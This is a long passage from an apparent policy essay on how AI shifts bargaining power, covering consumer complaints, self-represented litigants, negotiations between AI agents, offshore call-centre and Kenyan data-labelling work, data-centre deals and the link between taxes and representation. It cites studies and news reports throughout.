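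*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the same agency's complaints. By late 2024, AI had written or heavily edited about 19.9% of the text from areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% from areas with more. But the share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. These figures describe areas rather than individuals, so the people who use AI in a less educated area may be its better educated residents.

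AI could leave people who don't use it worse off. If a company has a fixed budget for refunds, people who use AI to polish their complaints may get money that would otherwise have gone to people who wrote their own. Shin and colleagues suggest that the agency build writing help for everyone into its complaint form and check whether companies respond similarly to complaints with similar facts.

### Courts and appeals

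AI also appears to be bringing more people to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those from prisoners. People represented themselves in about 11% of these cases for almost two decades, but in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds nearly the same rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%. People without lawyers had filed another 29,323 suits in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

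Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found that the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase in cases, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data cannot prove it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts offers rising consumer debt and defaults as another explanation. Filings by people without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included a deep recession.

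Hard times probably explain only a small part of the increase. By 2025 the number of cases was 79% above its earlier average, a much larger rise than the recession produced. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, even though debt should have led creditors to sue more people who can't afford a lawyer. Almost all the growth came from cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs, which nearly doubled. Creditors sue mostly in state courts, though, so much of the effect of debt could be missing from federal figures.

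The increase in the share of people representing themselves is concentrated in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. The share barely changed in more complex categories, such as patents and appeals against decisions on disability benefits and workplace benefit plans. In those appeals, the claimant has to find a legal error in an existing record. AI probably helps more at an earlier stage, when someone asks an insurer or a benefits office to reconsider a refusal, because that is closer to writing a complaint to a bank.

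AI may also help people get to court without helping them win. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and Shah and Levy find little sign that the quality of their cases has changed since. Besides drafting documents, a lawyer gathers evidence, questions witnesses and decides which arguments to drop. Shah and Levy cite experimental evidence that legal help improves results, so AI is a poor reason to cut funding for legal aid, though it may justify shifting legal aid lawyers' time from drafting to hearings.

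A case that would lose in court can still bring a settlement, because the defendant has to pay to answer it. This gives people without lawyers some bargaining power that their loss rate in court doesn't reflect. It gives the same power to people with bad claims, including claims against small landlords and shopkeepers who can't easily afford a defence.

### When the other side responds

Courts and complaint services can't expand fast enough to handle everything AI can write. Shah and Levy counted the filings, orders and other entries that self-represented cases produced in each case's first 180 days. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its level before AI, because there were more cases and each produced more paperwork. The cases took about as long to finish as before, so judges had more of them to deal with.

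Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Its chief operating officer writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that AI can make a big difference to vulnerable people and those who struggle with language. But some submissions the service receives are far too long or cite laws and past decisions that do not exist. In a small sample, AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of responses to the service's initial assessments. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, and some were charging their clients significant fees for this.

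Long submissions delay everyone else in the queue. A caseworker who spends two hours on each case can finish 20 in a 40-hour week, but only 15 if a third of the cases take four hours. The delay does most harm to people who need the money soon, and a company that already has the money may welcome it. Using AI to write more may make sense for each person, but when many do it, they can weaken the service that gives them all bargaining power.

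Companies can also automate refusals. Suppose 100 customers have valid claims of $400 each, and every appeal succeeds but costs the company $100 to handle. Paying everyone at once would cost $40,000. If the company refuses everyone and only 30 customers appeal, it pays $15,000. If AI helps 90 customers appeal, it pays $45,000, so paying everyone at once would be cheaper. But if the company's own AI cuts the cost of handling an appeal to $10, refusing everyone costs $36,900 and is again the cheaper choice. A penalty of $100 for each overturned refusal would make refusing everyone cost more than paying the claims.

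Harris reports few complaints so far about companies' use of AI, but warns that a rigid automated system could filter out complex cases or miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. An appeal is also worth much less if the same software decides it.

AI that decides complaints can respond to how people write, just as human handlers do. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested three AI systems on 1,000 American financial complaints. Two of the systems first rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to suggest writers of different ages, locations, education levels and social backgrounds, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The systems favoured styles that suggested older, more educated and better-off writers, but the differences in how often each group was awarded money were all within half a percentage point. Changing facts that mattered to the case had an effect at least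 49 times as large as the largest gap between styles.

Individual decisions were less reassuring, because two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some of the rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded the suspect ones. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style nearly removed the education and class gaps in one system, but it reversed two gaps in another and didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

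If a complaint's success depends partly on how it happens to be worded, people who can submit more versions have an advantage. Suppose a borderline complaint has a 20% chance of success with any one wording. Five independent attempts would raise the chance to 67%. Someone whose AI keeps resubmitting could win where an equally deserving person who writes once would lose, unless the company limits repeat claims.

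### Agents on both sides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks, such as negotiating, on someone's behalf. If both sides in a negotiation have one, the result may depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees and their own belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The employees' agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult the employee it represented.

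Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the real one, whose deals people honoured, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two other versions, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

In these mixed versions, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold at least twice across the four versions. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are about a fifth of a typical price. One owner's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

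People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

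The experiment was a small pilot in which volunteers from an AI company traded cheap goods with colleagues. A company that negotiates with customers for profit would have more reason to exploit any weakness in the customers' agents. The price gap therefore can't be used to predict what would happen in consumer markets. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because people who don't know that their agent is losing them money have no reason to replace it or complain.

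*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and property between agents that used nine models. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with negotiations between two copies of a strong model, a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more when it bought from the strong model and received 7% to 14% less when it sold to it.

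In general, the seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. With the weakest model as the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With the weakest model as the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. If this holds elsewhere, a weak agent would cost a freelancer selling their work more than it would cost a shopper. But the difference may come from the experiment's design, since only the seller knew the wholesale cost and negotiations started from a published retail price.

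Some agents overspent, which would hurt poor users most. The worst model exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, and breaches were more common when the budget was low. Agents with large budgets often told the seller how much they could spend, and some then paid more than the retail price. If a worker's agent revealed its owner's limit in the same way, an employer could offer the lowest wage the worker would accept. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones breached budgets less often, so these errors should become rarer, though a gap between cheap and expensive agents could remain even as both improve.

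### Unequal access to agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in their quality and number. Access depends on price, language, internet connections and knowing how to use an agent. Quality includes reliability and speed as well as intelligence, and it depends heavily on which other systems an agent can use. An agent that can read a customer's bank records and file a claim is more useful than an equally intelligent one that can only give advice.

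Having more agents helps because they can work in parallel. A landlord with 1,000 agents could contest every tenant's claim at once, while a tenant with one agent can pursue only one claim at a time. But Sharp and colleagues note that extra agents add less when they are alike, and that several cheap agents can sometimes outperform one expensive one. A tenant who has one good claim needs only one good agent to pursue it. The number of agents matters most when the outcome depends on searching widely or sending more applications than anyone else.

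Companies have an incentive to offer a basic AI agent cheaply to attract users, and to charge much more for the best one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, prevent a single company from controlling access. But someone still has to pay for the computers and know how to set up the agent, which is harder in poorer countries. People with few other sources of help are also likely to depend more on their agent, so a fault or a price rise would hurt them more.

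The stronger side may also be able to block the weaker party's agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms use technical barriers and terms of service to block agents acting for their own users. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over such an agent, and in a preliminary ruling the court moved towards requiring the platform's permission as well as the user's. If that becomes the rule, a shop could refuse to deal with the agents that bargain hardest.

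Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to have an AI agent use it for them. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent specific harms. Platforms have reasons for some restrictions, including fraud and heavy traffic, and they can find it hard to tell an agent from a malicious bot. But a general power to block agents would let the stronger party decide whether the weaker one may have a representative.

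*The Coasean Singularity?* finds that the outcomes of using AI agents in digital markets depend on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. An assistant supplied by a shop may find a customer the best product there, but the shop has little reason to let it mention a cheaper one next door.

### Krier's case for bargaining by agents

The most hopeful account of AI agents is that they could make possible bargains that people never attempt today. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy enough, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a payment without any regulation. In practice it is hard to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could remove most of this difficulty. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

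In one of the essay's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the AI agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price. If the extra emissions are worth $2 million to the factory and the residents would accept $50 each, or $500,000 in total, splitting the difference equally gives the residents $1.25 million, or $125 each. Without agents, bringing 10,000 people to an agreement might cost more than that, and one person could hold out for a huge payment.

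This example assumes that the residents have a right to clean air. If the factory instead has the right to pollute, the residents would have to offer it $2 million to stop, but clean air is worth only $500,000 to them. The factory pollutes in both cases, but the residents get nothing in the second. Krier accepts that someone must first decide who starts with which rights, and leaves that choice to the courts and democratic politics. Wealth also affects the bargain. In another of Krier's examples, a poor farmer sells a pollution right cheaply because he or she needs cash immediately. An agent can find the best available offer, but the farmer still can't afford to wait for a better one.

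Krier proposes a baseline agent service for people who can't afford one, similar to the public defenders who represent poor people accused of crimes. The government could pay for it with vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, or give everyone an equal allowance of computing power. Support would be generous for legal, medical and civic decisions, but not for parking disputes. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency", under which every citizen is entitled to a good enough agent.

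Vouchers for AI agents have an advantage over a government-run agent because someone appealing against a benefits office needs an agent that the office doesn't control.

Krier expects the cost to fall quickly, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike a phone, an agent in a negotiation may work less well when the other side has a better one. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when the seller's agent was Opus and the buyer's was Haiku, and $18.63 when both were Opus. A baseline service would therefore have to improve as companies' agents improve.

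A reader commenting on the essay raises a different problem, which is that some of the effort of bargaining is useful. When a careful letter took an evening to write, it showed that the sender cared about the claim. If anyone can produce one in seconds, institutions may look for another sign of seriousness, such as a fee or a visit in person. Those requirements would be hardest on people with little money or free time.

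### When cheap representation narrows the gap

In the $400 dispute, the outcome depends heavily on how the bank responds. In each row of the table, the two sides split the difference between the least the customer would accept and the most the bank would pay.

| Situation | Customer's cost | Bank's cost | Customer's chance of winning | Refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses AI | $250 | $100 | 60% | $0 |
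| Only the customer uses AI | $40 | $100 | 60% | $270 |
| Both use AI | $40 | $10 | 60% | $225 |
| Both use AI, and the bank's argues better | $40 | $10 | 40% | $145 |
| Both use AI, but delay halves what winning is worth to the customer | $40 | $10 | 60% | $165 |
| The bank uses AI and blocks the customer's agent | $250 | $10 | 60% | $0 |

A mediocre agent is much better than none for someone who would otherwise have given up. Even when the other side has a better agent, the customer gets $145 instead of nothing. Cheap representation therefore narrows the gap most where people have good claims that they never pursue, as long as someone independent decides the dispute on its facts and has time to read the case. As both sides' costs fall towards zero, the refund approaches $240, the average value of the claim, and negotiating skill makes almost no difference.

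The gap is more likely to widen where both sides already had representation, because the quality of their agents then affects the outcome more. It can also widen when many people compete for something in fixed supply, such as a cheap flat or a limited grant. Giving everyone the same agent does not increase the number of people who succeed, and those who can afford a better agent, or hundreds of them, can still get ahead of the rest.

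Cheap representation helps people least when they have no claim to enforce. If a lease lets the landlord raise the rent at will, a well-argued letter does little for the tenant unless the tenant can afford to move or other tenants will also refuse to pay.

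## Developing countries and their workers

A poorer country has no legal claim to the work that foreign companies send it, so it has to offer them something they want. For half a century, poorer countries have mainly offered cheap labour. Some also have minerals, energy, a large market or data about their people, and almost all have votes in international bodies. AI lets companies do without some of that labour. But AI needs metals, electricity and places to build data centres, so a country could lose bargaining power over labour and gain it over these resources.

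### When a machine undercuts an offshore worker

A company sends work abroad when the foreign wage plus the cost of distance is less than the cost of doing the work at home. The cost of distance includes offices, extra managers, the contractor's profit, and mistakes caused by working across languages and time zones. Once a machine can do the work, the foreign worker also has to cost less than the machine.

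Call centres show how this affects pay. Filipino call-centre workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, according to Fortune (2026), while the American average is $2,866. Clients pay more than the wage, though. Context.ph's *AI boosts BPO productivity, talent shortage bites* puts the Philippine industry's revenue at $21,000 a year for each full-time worker, or $1,750 a month. Suppose the worker gets $850 of that and the other $900 is the cost of having the work done abroad. If the client's only alternative were an American on $2,866, the Filipino wage could rise to $1,966 before the client would save money by hiring the American. AI lowers that limit by giving the client a cheaper alternative.

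| Client's cheapest alternative | Monthly cost of the alternative | Highest wage the Filipino worker could get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American worker | $2,866 | $1,966 |
| AI | $1,750 | $850 |
| AI | $1,400 | $500 |
| AI | $1,100 | $200 |

When AI costs $1,750, the worker keeps the job but has no chance of a raise. At $1,100, the most an employer would pay the worker is below the bottom of the industry's pay range, so the employer gives the work to AI. This is the same automation threat, but it is worse for the offshore worker because offshore work carries a cost of distance that software doesn't.

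AI can already be cheaper than workers in developing countries. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolved. If a Filipino worker handles 1,000 queries a month, the client pays $1.75 for each. AI can't resolve every query, but if it resolves 60%, the client pays $594 for those and $700 for people to handle the rest, saving about a quarter and needing 60% fewer workers. Cheaper support may encourage companies to offer more of it, but the number of queries would have to grow to two and a half times its current level to keep everyone employed.

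AI can also prevent new jobs from being created in developing countries. A company setting up customer support for the first time may use AI software from the start and never open an office in Manila. Filipino workers then have one fewer employer to choose from.

### Outsourced services in the Philippines and India

Call-centre employment in the Philippines has kept growing so far, even though the Brookings Institution rated 86% of a customer service worker's tasks as highly automatable. Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces* reports an industry group's count of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million forecast for 2026.

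Fortune also reports that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 4% in March 2026, while India's stayed at around 7%. These figures are weaker evidence, because the pandemic had raised unemployment in 2021 and a national rate can hide what happens in one industry.

The Philippine industry's main association has lowered its forecasts for 2028. In 2022 it expected 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue. It now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion, as Cruz (2026) reports in *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets*. In the worse case, the industry would earn 8% more than in 2025 with about 3% fewer workers. Contact centres provided 89% of the industry's jobs in 2024, according to AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies, so the industry has little other work for people who lose those jobs.

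The association blames competition as well as AI. Clients can now choose among South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica, so a Filipino worker who asks for a raise risks losing the job to a worker in Cairo as well as to software. Revenue per worker rose by 5% in 2026, but this doesn't show that workers can demand more, because AI that makes a beginner nearly as good as a veteran raises revenue and also makes the veteran easier to replace. Nobody has published figures on Philippine outsourcing jobs by age, as Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* points out, so it is impossible to tell whether young Filipinos are losing first jobs as young Americans seem to be.

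India has the larger outsourcing industry, with much more software work. Tata Consultancy Services, its biggest technology services company, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason, but the company sells AI services and would have reasons to deny it either way.

### Fewer routes out of poverty

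Most countries that became rich moved people from farms into factories. Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) found that this has become harder: in countries that industrialised recently, manufacturing's share of employment peaked at a lower level, and at a lower national income, than in earlier industrialisers. Rodrik later argued that new technology makes low wages less of an advantage, because modern production needs skills and precise equipment that cheap labour can't replace. Selling office services to foreign clients looked like another route to growth, but it is the one AI threatens most directly.

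When a country loses factories, its workers lose bargaining power as well as income. A factory puts hundreds of people in one place, where they can organise, and it gives farm labourers another employer. Without factories, many people work for themselves or in informal jobs with no contract. In sub-Saharan Africa, 85% of employment is informal, according to *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

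Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries have made over half a century of joining the world economy. They expect AI to save labour and natural resources and to concentrate profits in a few companies. The savings would reduce demand for what poorer countries sell, and most of these companies would be in rich countries. A government can tax domestic winners from automation to compensate the losers, but the Philippines can't easily tax an American company that no longer needs Filipino workers. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose changes to international economic rules as well as national policies.

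AI cannot yet do most of the work that people in poor countries do. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, and that the risk is more than three times as high in rich countries. But the average includes farmers and market traders, and the jobs at risk include the office work that these countries export. A joint International Labour Organization and World Bank paper covering 135 countries, summarised in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*, finds that disruption may reach poorer countries before productivity gains do. This is plausible because workers who serve foreign clients are already online and replaceable, while farmers without a reliable connection get no help from AI.

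Forecasts of AI's effect on national income mostly favour rich countries. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of each country's work AI could affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the technology. Using these estimates in a model of the world economy, they found that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries, and that better preparation would probably not close the gap. One reason, according to the OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), is that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

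The World Bank is more hopeful. It thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. That condition is hard to meet, since poor countries have struggled to improve these things for decades.

None of these forecasts measures bargaining power. A country could fall further behind richer countries and still gain bargaining power if its own income grows, because a government with more money can wait longer for a good offer. It could also grow quickly but lose bargaining power by depending on one foreign supplier for the technology behind that growth.

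### Data workers in Kenya

Data workers label images, check AI systems' answers and remove violent posts from social media. AI companies need this work, but they can get it from many countries. *AI's Political Impact* describes the market as a monopsony, in which a few contractors hire from a huge worldwide pool of workers. In 2023, some Kenyan data labellers earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

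Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, examined the contractor Sama, which has over 3,000 workers in Kenya. Sama raised its lowest monthly pay there to 30,805 shillings ($238) in August 2025. That is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years of service. Its score fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3. Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites, and they relied on interviews with 32 workers, who may have been unhappier than most. The assessment led Sama to change its overtime policy so that compulsory meetings and corrections count as paid time.

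Workers in Kenya who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama earned about 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to the Associated Press report *Kenya* (Musambi, 2024). One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022 over working conditions. In January 2023 Meta and Sama ended their moderation work in Kenya, and more than 180 people lost their jobs. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) recounts the moderators' allegation that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. *Kenya*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that journalists later found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana.

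Even so, in May 2023 more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* calls Africa's first content moderators' union. When moderators went to court, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based there and did not employ them. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, and in April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group, was still calling for compensation for data workers, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

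The workers' court victory did not keep the work in Kenya. Two months after the appeal ruling, the Kenyan government introduced a bill that would make contractors, rather than their clients, liable for workers' claims. President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again". Meta denies asking for the bill, which workers have challenged in court. SOMO suggests that Meta may not have needed to ask, because contractors had already made clear that the work could be moved elsewhere.

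In April 2026 Meta ended another contract, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi. Sama had asked Meta for an extension but didn't get one, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. Two months earlier, some of the workers had told Swedish newspapers that they had to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that they got six days' notice. Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Slop News. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation but doesn't prove it.

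Sama's failure to keep the contract shows why it is hard for data workers to gain much from their employer. A contractor that depends on a few clients has little bargaining power. Suppose it would cost Meta $300 per job to move work from Kenya to Ghana. If Kenyan workers won terms that added more than $300 per job to the cost of the contract, Meta would save money by leaving. Workers could ask for more if their union covered both countries or if they could hold Meta itself responsible. According to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling should help them bargain with employers that can't move the work.

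### What companies cannot move

Kenya did better against Uber than against Meta. When regulators proposed limiting commissions to 15% of each fare, Uber was taking 25% and its rival Bolt 20%. Both companies warned that the limit would drive away investment. The government set it at 18% in 2022, and Uber sued to block it. Drivers went on strike, and Uber dropped the case. On a fare of 1,000 shillings, an Uber driver should now keep 820 instead of 750. The drivers' union alleges that the companies still take too much, so drivers may not be getting the full benefit.

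A large market gives a government bargaining power over companies that want to sell there, but much less over companies that only hire there. If Uber leaves Kenya, it loses its Kenyan customers, whereas a company that only hires workers in Kenya may be able to move the work to Ghana. AI could increase the bargaining power that developing countries get from their markets, because AI companies want users everywhere and more than 80% of the world's people live in these countries. Poor users bring in little money, though, which limits how much a company will concede to keep them.

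Data gives people less bargaining power than they might expect. Each user's data adds very little to what a company can learn from similar people, so one person who withholds it has almost no effect. A whole country could withhold more, but in many poorer countries the data is scattered across agencies, informal records and small language communities. India has done better by building public systems. Its government-provided payments network carried about 70% of the country's digital payments by volume in the 2023–24 fiscal year, so Indian shops don't have to accept whatever terms a private network offers.

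Minerals could be a stronger source of bargaining power, because AI hardware depends on several raw materials that come mainly from developing countries. *AI's Political Impact* argues that extraction alone rarely gives these countries leverage, because most lack the plants to process what they mine. A country that stops exporting ore loses income at once, while its customers can draw on their stocks and look for another supplier. China's restrictions on rare earths have more effect because China also controls the processing. Mineral income can also make a government less dependent on its taxpayers, which may leave citizens with less bargaining power even when the state negotiates well.

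A country has the most bargaining power over a data centre after a company has built it. Before construction, the company can play governments against one another. India has offered foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Once the company has built, it can't move the building, so the government can raise taxes or charge more for electricity. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Companies expect this, so they ask for guarantees before building or invest less. They also keep some bargaining power after construction, because a data centre needs new chips every few years and its owner can stop sending them.

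Developing countries have formal power through their votes in international bodies, but dependence on richer countries can weaken it. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify a treaty on genetically modified organisms early, while those closer to the United States were slower or stayed out. The same could happen with rules on AI. India and the Philippines have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for trade and defence, though they may also have signed because they expected investment. Even if poorer countries voted together, they could not force a company to sell them chips.

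### Microsoft's data centre in Kenya

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya's Rift Valley. The companies later asked the Kenyan government to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity every year. The government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026).

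A guarantee like this moves the risk from the company to the country. Suppose Kenya had promised to buy $100 million of computing a year and its ministries needed only $40 million. Kenya would have paid $60 million for capacity it didn't use, perhaps while cutting other spending. Without the guarantee, Microsoft would have carried that loss.

Ruto gave a different explanation, saying that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the site (Tom's Hardware). Particle.news' *MicrosoftG42 Kenya Data Center Plan Stalls Over Power, Payment Demands* puts the planned site at about 100 megawatts at first and 1,000 eventually, against a national peak of 2,444. The full site would have used power equal to 41% of that peak, which is close to Ruto's claim, but the first stage only 4%. Power was therefore a real obstacle to the whole plan, but the guarantee probably mattered more for the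 first stage.

Neither side has obtained what it wanted. Kenya has no data centre, but it has avoided a yearly bill and kept its electricity for other users. Microsoft and G42 did not get a guaranteed income, though they can invest elsewhere. A Kenyan official, John Tanui, told Bloomberg that talks were continuing, and the project may shrink (Quartz (2026)). Kenya's geothermal fields attracted the companies but did not persuade them to accept the risk. Kenya could still refuse their terms because its ministries can buy computing from abroad. A country that badly needed the announcement might have signed, and its larger data centre would have reflected a weak bargaining position.

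### Cheap expertise

The strongest argument for AI in poorer countries is that it supplies expertise they lack. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit (Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026)). The World Bank favours "small AI", its term for cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools can help a nurse screen patients or a farmer plan around the weather.

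Two randomised trials show that the gains can be real but uneven. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well gained at least 15%, while those that had been doing badly did around 10% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

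Google DeepMind reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor, which it developed, raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. That would move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of those without the tutor. Stronger pupils gained most, as stronger businesses had in Kenya.

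Better results at school or in business raise productivity, but not always bargaining power. A pupil who learns more maths gains bargaining power if several employers want the skill, but not if the only office in town has replaced its clerks with software. Governments may gain bargaining power more directly. A small finance ministry could use AI to check a mining contract that it would once have signed without a specialist lawyer. The mining company will have AI too, but may gain less from it because it already had specialist lawyers.

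### Open-weight models and foreign suppliers

Open-weight models can improve the terms a country gets from a foreign AI supplier, even if the country never uses them. Suppose the supplier's service is worth 100 to a health ministry and costs 10 to provide, while the ministry could get 20 from its existing staff and software. The surplus from a deal is 70, so with an equal split the ministry pays 45 and keeps 55. If the ministry could instead get 50 from running an open-weight model, after paying for computers and engineers, the surplus falls to 40, and the ministry pays 30 and keeps 70. Employers gain leverage over workers in the same way when they can threaten to automate, but here the weaker party has the credible replacement.

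The threat depends on the country being able to run the model it downloads, which requires chips or a cloud company that has them. A few major powers control both, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018. A poorer country that no longer depends on one company's model may therefore still need another company's computers to run its replacement.

Building all of its own AI infrastructure is rarely a good choice for a developing country. *AI's Political Impact* warns that national chip factories and data centres are expensive, lose the savings that come from scale, and often still need foreign parts. It recommends using several suppliers, choosing systems that work together, and negotiating jointly with other countries. Joint purchasing could give small countries more bargaining power, as a union does for workers, because a supplier that can ignore one government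 may not want to lose many customers at once. The arrangement would fail, however, if one government accepted a private discount.

A country can also become more dependent as AI becomes more useful. Suppose a later version of the service is worth 200 to the ministry. By then the ministry has dismissed the staff who did this work, and it has nobody who can run an open-weight model. Its fallback is worth zero, so it pays 105 and keeps 95. It is better off than when it kept 70, but it now keeps less than half of the value, and if the supplier leaves, the ministry's clinics have nothing to replace the service.

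## When a state no longer needs its people's taxes

Taxpayers have some power over a government because unwilling people are expensive to tax. Suppose a king would collect 100 a year if his subjects accepted his rule, but would keep only 40 after paying for soldiers and inspectors if they resisted. Their cooperation is worth 60 a year to him, so he gains by granting anything that costs him less than that, such as a court of appeal or an assembly that votes on taxes. If his subjects' incomes halve, both sums halve, and their cooperation is worth only 30.

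AI could shrink wages while the government gets its revenue from the companies that own the machines. Several writers think citizens would then lose their influence over the state. Their argument draws on an old theory about taxes and representation, and on what happened to countries that found oil.

### How taxpayers won a say

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how European rulers took the money for their wars from their subjects. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, and these concessions limited what later rulers could do.

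In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi argues that rulers collect as much revenue as they can, but that their subjects' bargaining power and the cost of collection limit them. Modern states rely on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but know that the state can punish them if they don't.

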